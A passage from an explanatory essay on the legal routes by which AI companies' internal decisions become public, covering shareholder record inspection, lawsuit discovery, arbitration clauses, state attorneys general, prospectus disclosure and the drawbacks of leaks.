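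This change can make conflicts of interest harder to detect, because minutes might show that an executive left the room before a vote, but not what the executive wrote to colleagues the week before. The list does include directors' and officers' independence questionnaires, so a shareholder can check what they declared. The company can require the shareholder to keep the documents confidential, and the public usually sees them only if the shareholder sues and quotes from them.

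Texas, where Tesla and SpaceX are incorporated, requires shareholders to have held shares for six months or to own 5 percent of the company's shares before they can inspect its records. In 2025 the state also excluded emails and text messages from inspection unless the company used them to carry out a corporate action.

A lawsuit can reveal far more through discovery, when witnesses answer questions under oath and each side hands over relevant documents. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but by then the public had seen Brockman's journal, the value of Altman's stakes and the texts from the week Altman was fired. The Delaware suits over xAI ended before trial, and the public knows much less about how Musk decided to build an AI company outside Tesla.

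Companies can avoid this exposure with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private hearing. The parties exchange fewer documents, the decision usually stays confidential, and claimants often can't combine their cases. For decades, until September 2025, the SEC discouraged companies from going public with such a clause for investors' claims. Many employment contracts also contain arbitration clauses, so a researcher who challenges a dismissal may never present the evidence in open court. Ownership thresholds have a similar effect. Tesla shareholders with less than 3 percent of the stock can't bring a derivative suit, so they never reach discovery.

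### Attorneys general and charities

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are usually too large and vague a group to do so. American states therefore let the attorney general enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. The attorney general can demand records, question officers, challenge a sale of the charity's assets and ask a court to remove its directors. These powers allowed Delaware and California to set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 without suing. The House Oversight Committee based its inquiry into Altman's investments on the risk of OpenAI misusing charitable funds.

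These powers don't reach an ordinary company, because its property isn't held for a charitable purpose. The law assumes that shareholders will protect themselves. A public benefit corporation is in the same position because, although it promises a public benefit, it holds no charitable assets. xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law until May 2024, when it gave up that status without announcing it. No attorney general had to approve the change, and CNBC reported it more than a year later.

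Attorneys general can still enforce other laws against any AI company, including consumer protection statutes and, in California, SB 53. They can use these laws to punish a misleading claim or a missing safety report, but not to investigate whether Anthropic's or SpaceX's directors put their own gain ahead of the public's safety. Even when they have power over a charity, they mostly investigate in private, so an inquiry can change a company's conduct without the public learning what was wrong.

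### What a prospectus reveals

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus that discloses its audited accounts, executives' pay, largest shareholders, legal disputes and related-party transactions. It must also attach its most important contracts, although it can black out some terms. The company is liable to investors for serious errors in the prospectus. Its directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show that they checked it carefully. A prospectus is therefore usually more reliable than a leak or an executive's testimony from memory.

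Prospectuses revealed the payments to Antonio Gracias's firm, the conditions attached to Musk's share awards, and the size of Anthropic's computing commitments. But the prospectuses came out after the boards had decided, and the public may see a prospectus only a few weeks before trading begins. After that, the company must publish quarterly accounts, an annual report on insiders' deals, and notice of certain major events within four business days.

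These rules now apply to SpaceX and Anthropic but not to OpenAI, which has put off its listing. Plans to list may affect executives' behavior beforehand, because they know that investors will eventually read about several years of their dealings. But the rules cover only what matters to investors. A company must warn them that a dangerous model could lead to lawsuits, but it doesn't have to publish the test results or say which employees wanted to wait.

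### The costs of exposure

Leaks can hurt the cause they are meant to help. In September 2026 The Information published a story about supposed new OpenAI designs that would make models harder to monitor. Korbak and his colleagues deny leaking it and say it undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. A leak about a model's hacking abilities or its safeguards could also help criminals. Companies can reduce this risk by giving staff a safe alternative to leaking. The three researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would also make it easier to discipline employees who ignore them.

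Republicans and Democrats want different things from OpenAI, but both have asked about its management, so partisanship is a poor explanation for all of the questions. Republicans led the House inquiry into Altman and the appeal to the SEC, while Democrats wrote the letters about Hugging Face and the dismissals. Politicians have their own reasons to investigate a famous company, but those reasons don't make a document false. OpenAI can fairly complain that some of these letters were written to get headlines, and none of them gives it the protections of a court.

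A competitor can use a lawsuit to damage a company or learn its plans, and Musk was a competitor when he sued OpenAI. Judges can limit this by letting only outside lawyers see sensitive documents and by making claimants pay for baseless cases. But a competitor may also be the only person with both the money and the will to sue. Musk's lawyers chose the most embarrassing evidence they could find, but OpenAI's witnesses could answer it under oath, which they could not have done with an anonymous leak.

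The hardest drawback to avoid is that people write less down. Fear of lawsuits had reportedly kept some OpenAI staff out of the Slack channel about Helion, and directors who have seen a colleague's old journal used as evidence may become just as careful. Delaware's limits on inspecting emails partly address this problem, since directors can write to each other more freely if shareholders are less likely to read the messages. Directors still have a selfish reason to keep good minutes, since gaps can count against them in court.

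American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an aviation accident out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate with the agency's investigators. A similar rule for AI incidents might make employees and directors more candid, but people injured by an AI system would have to prove the cause without the official findings.
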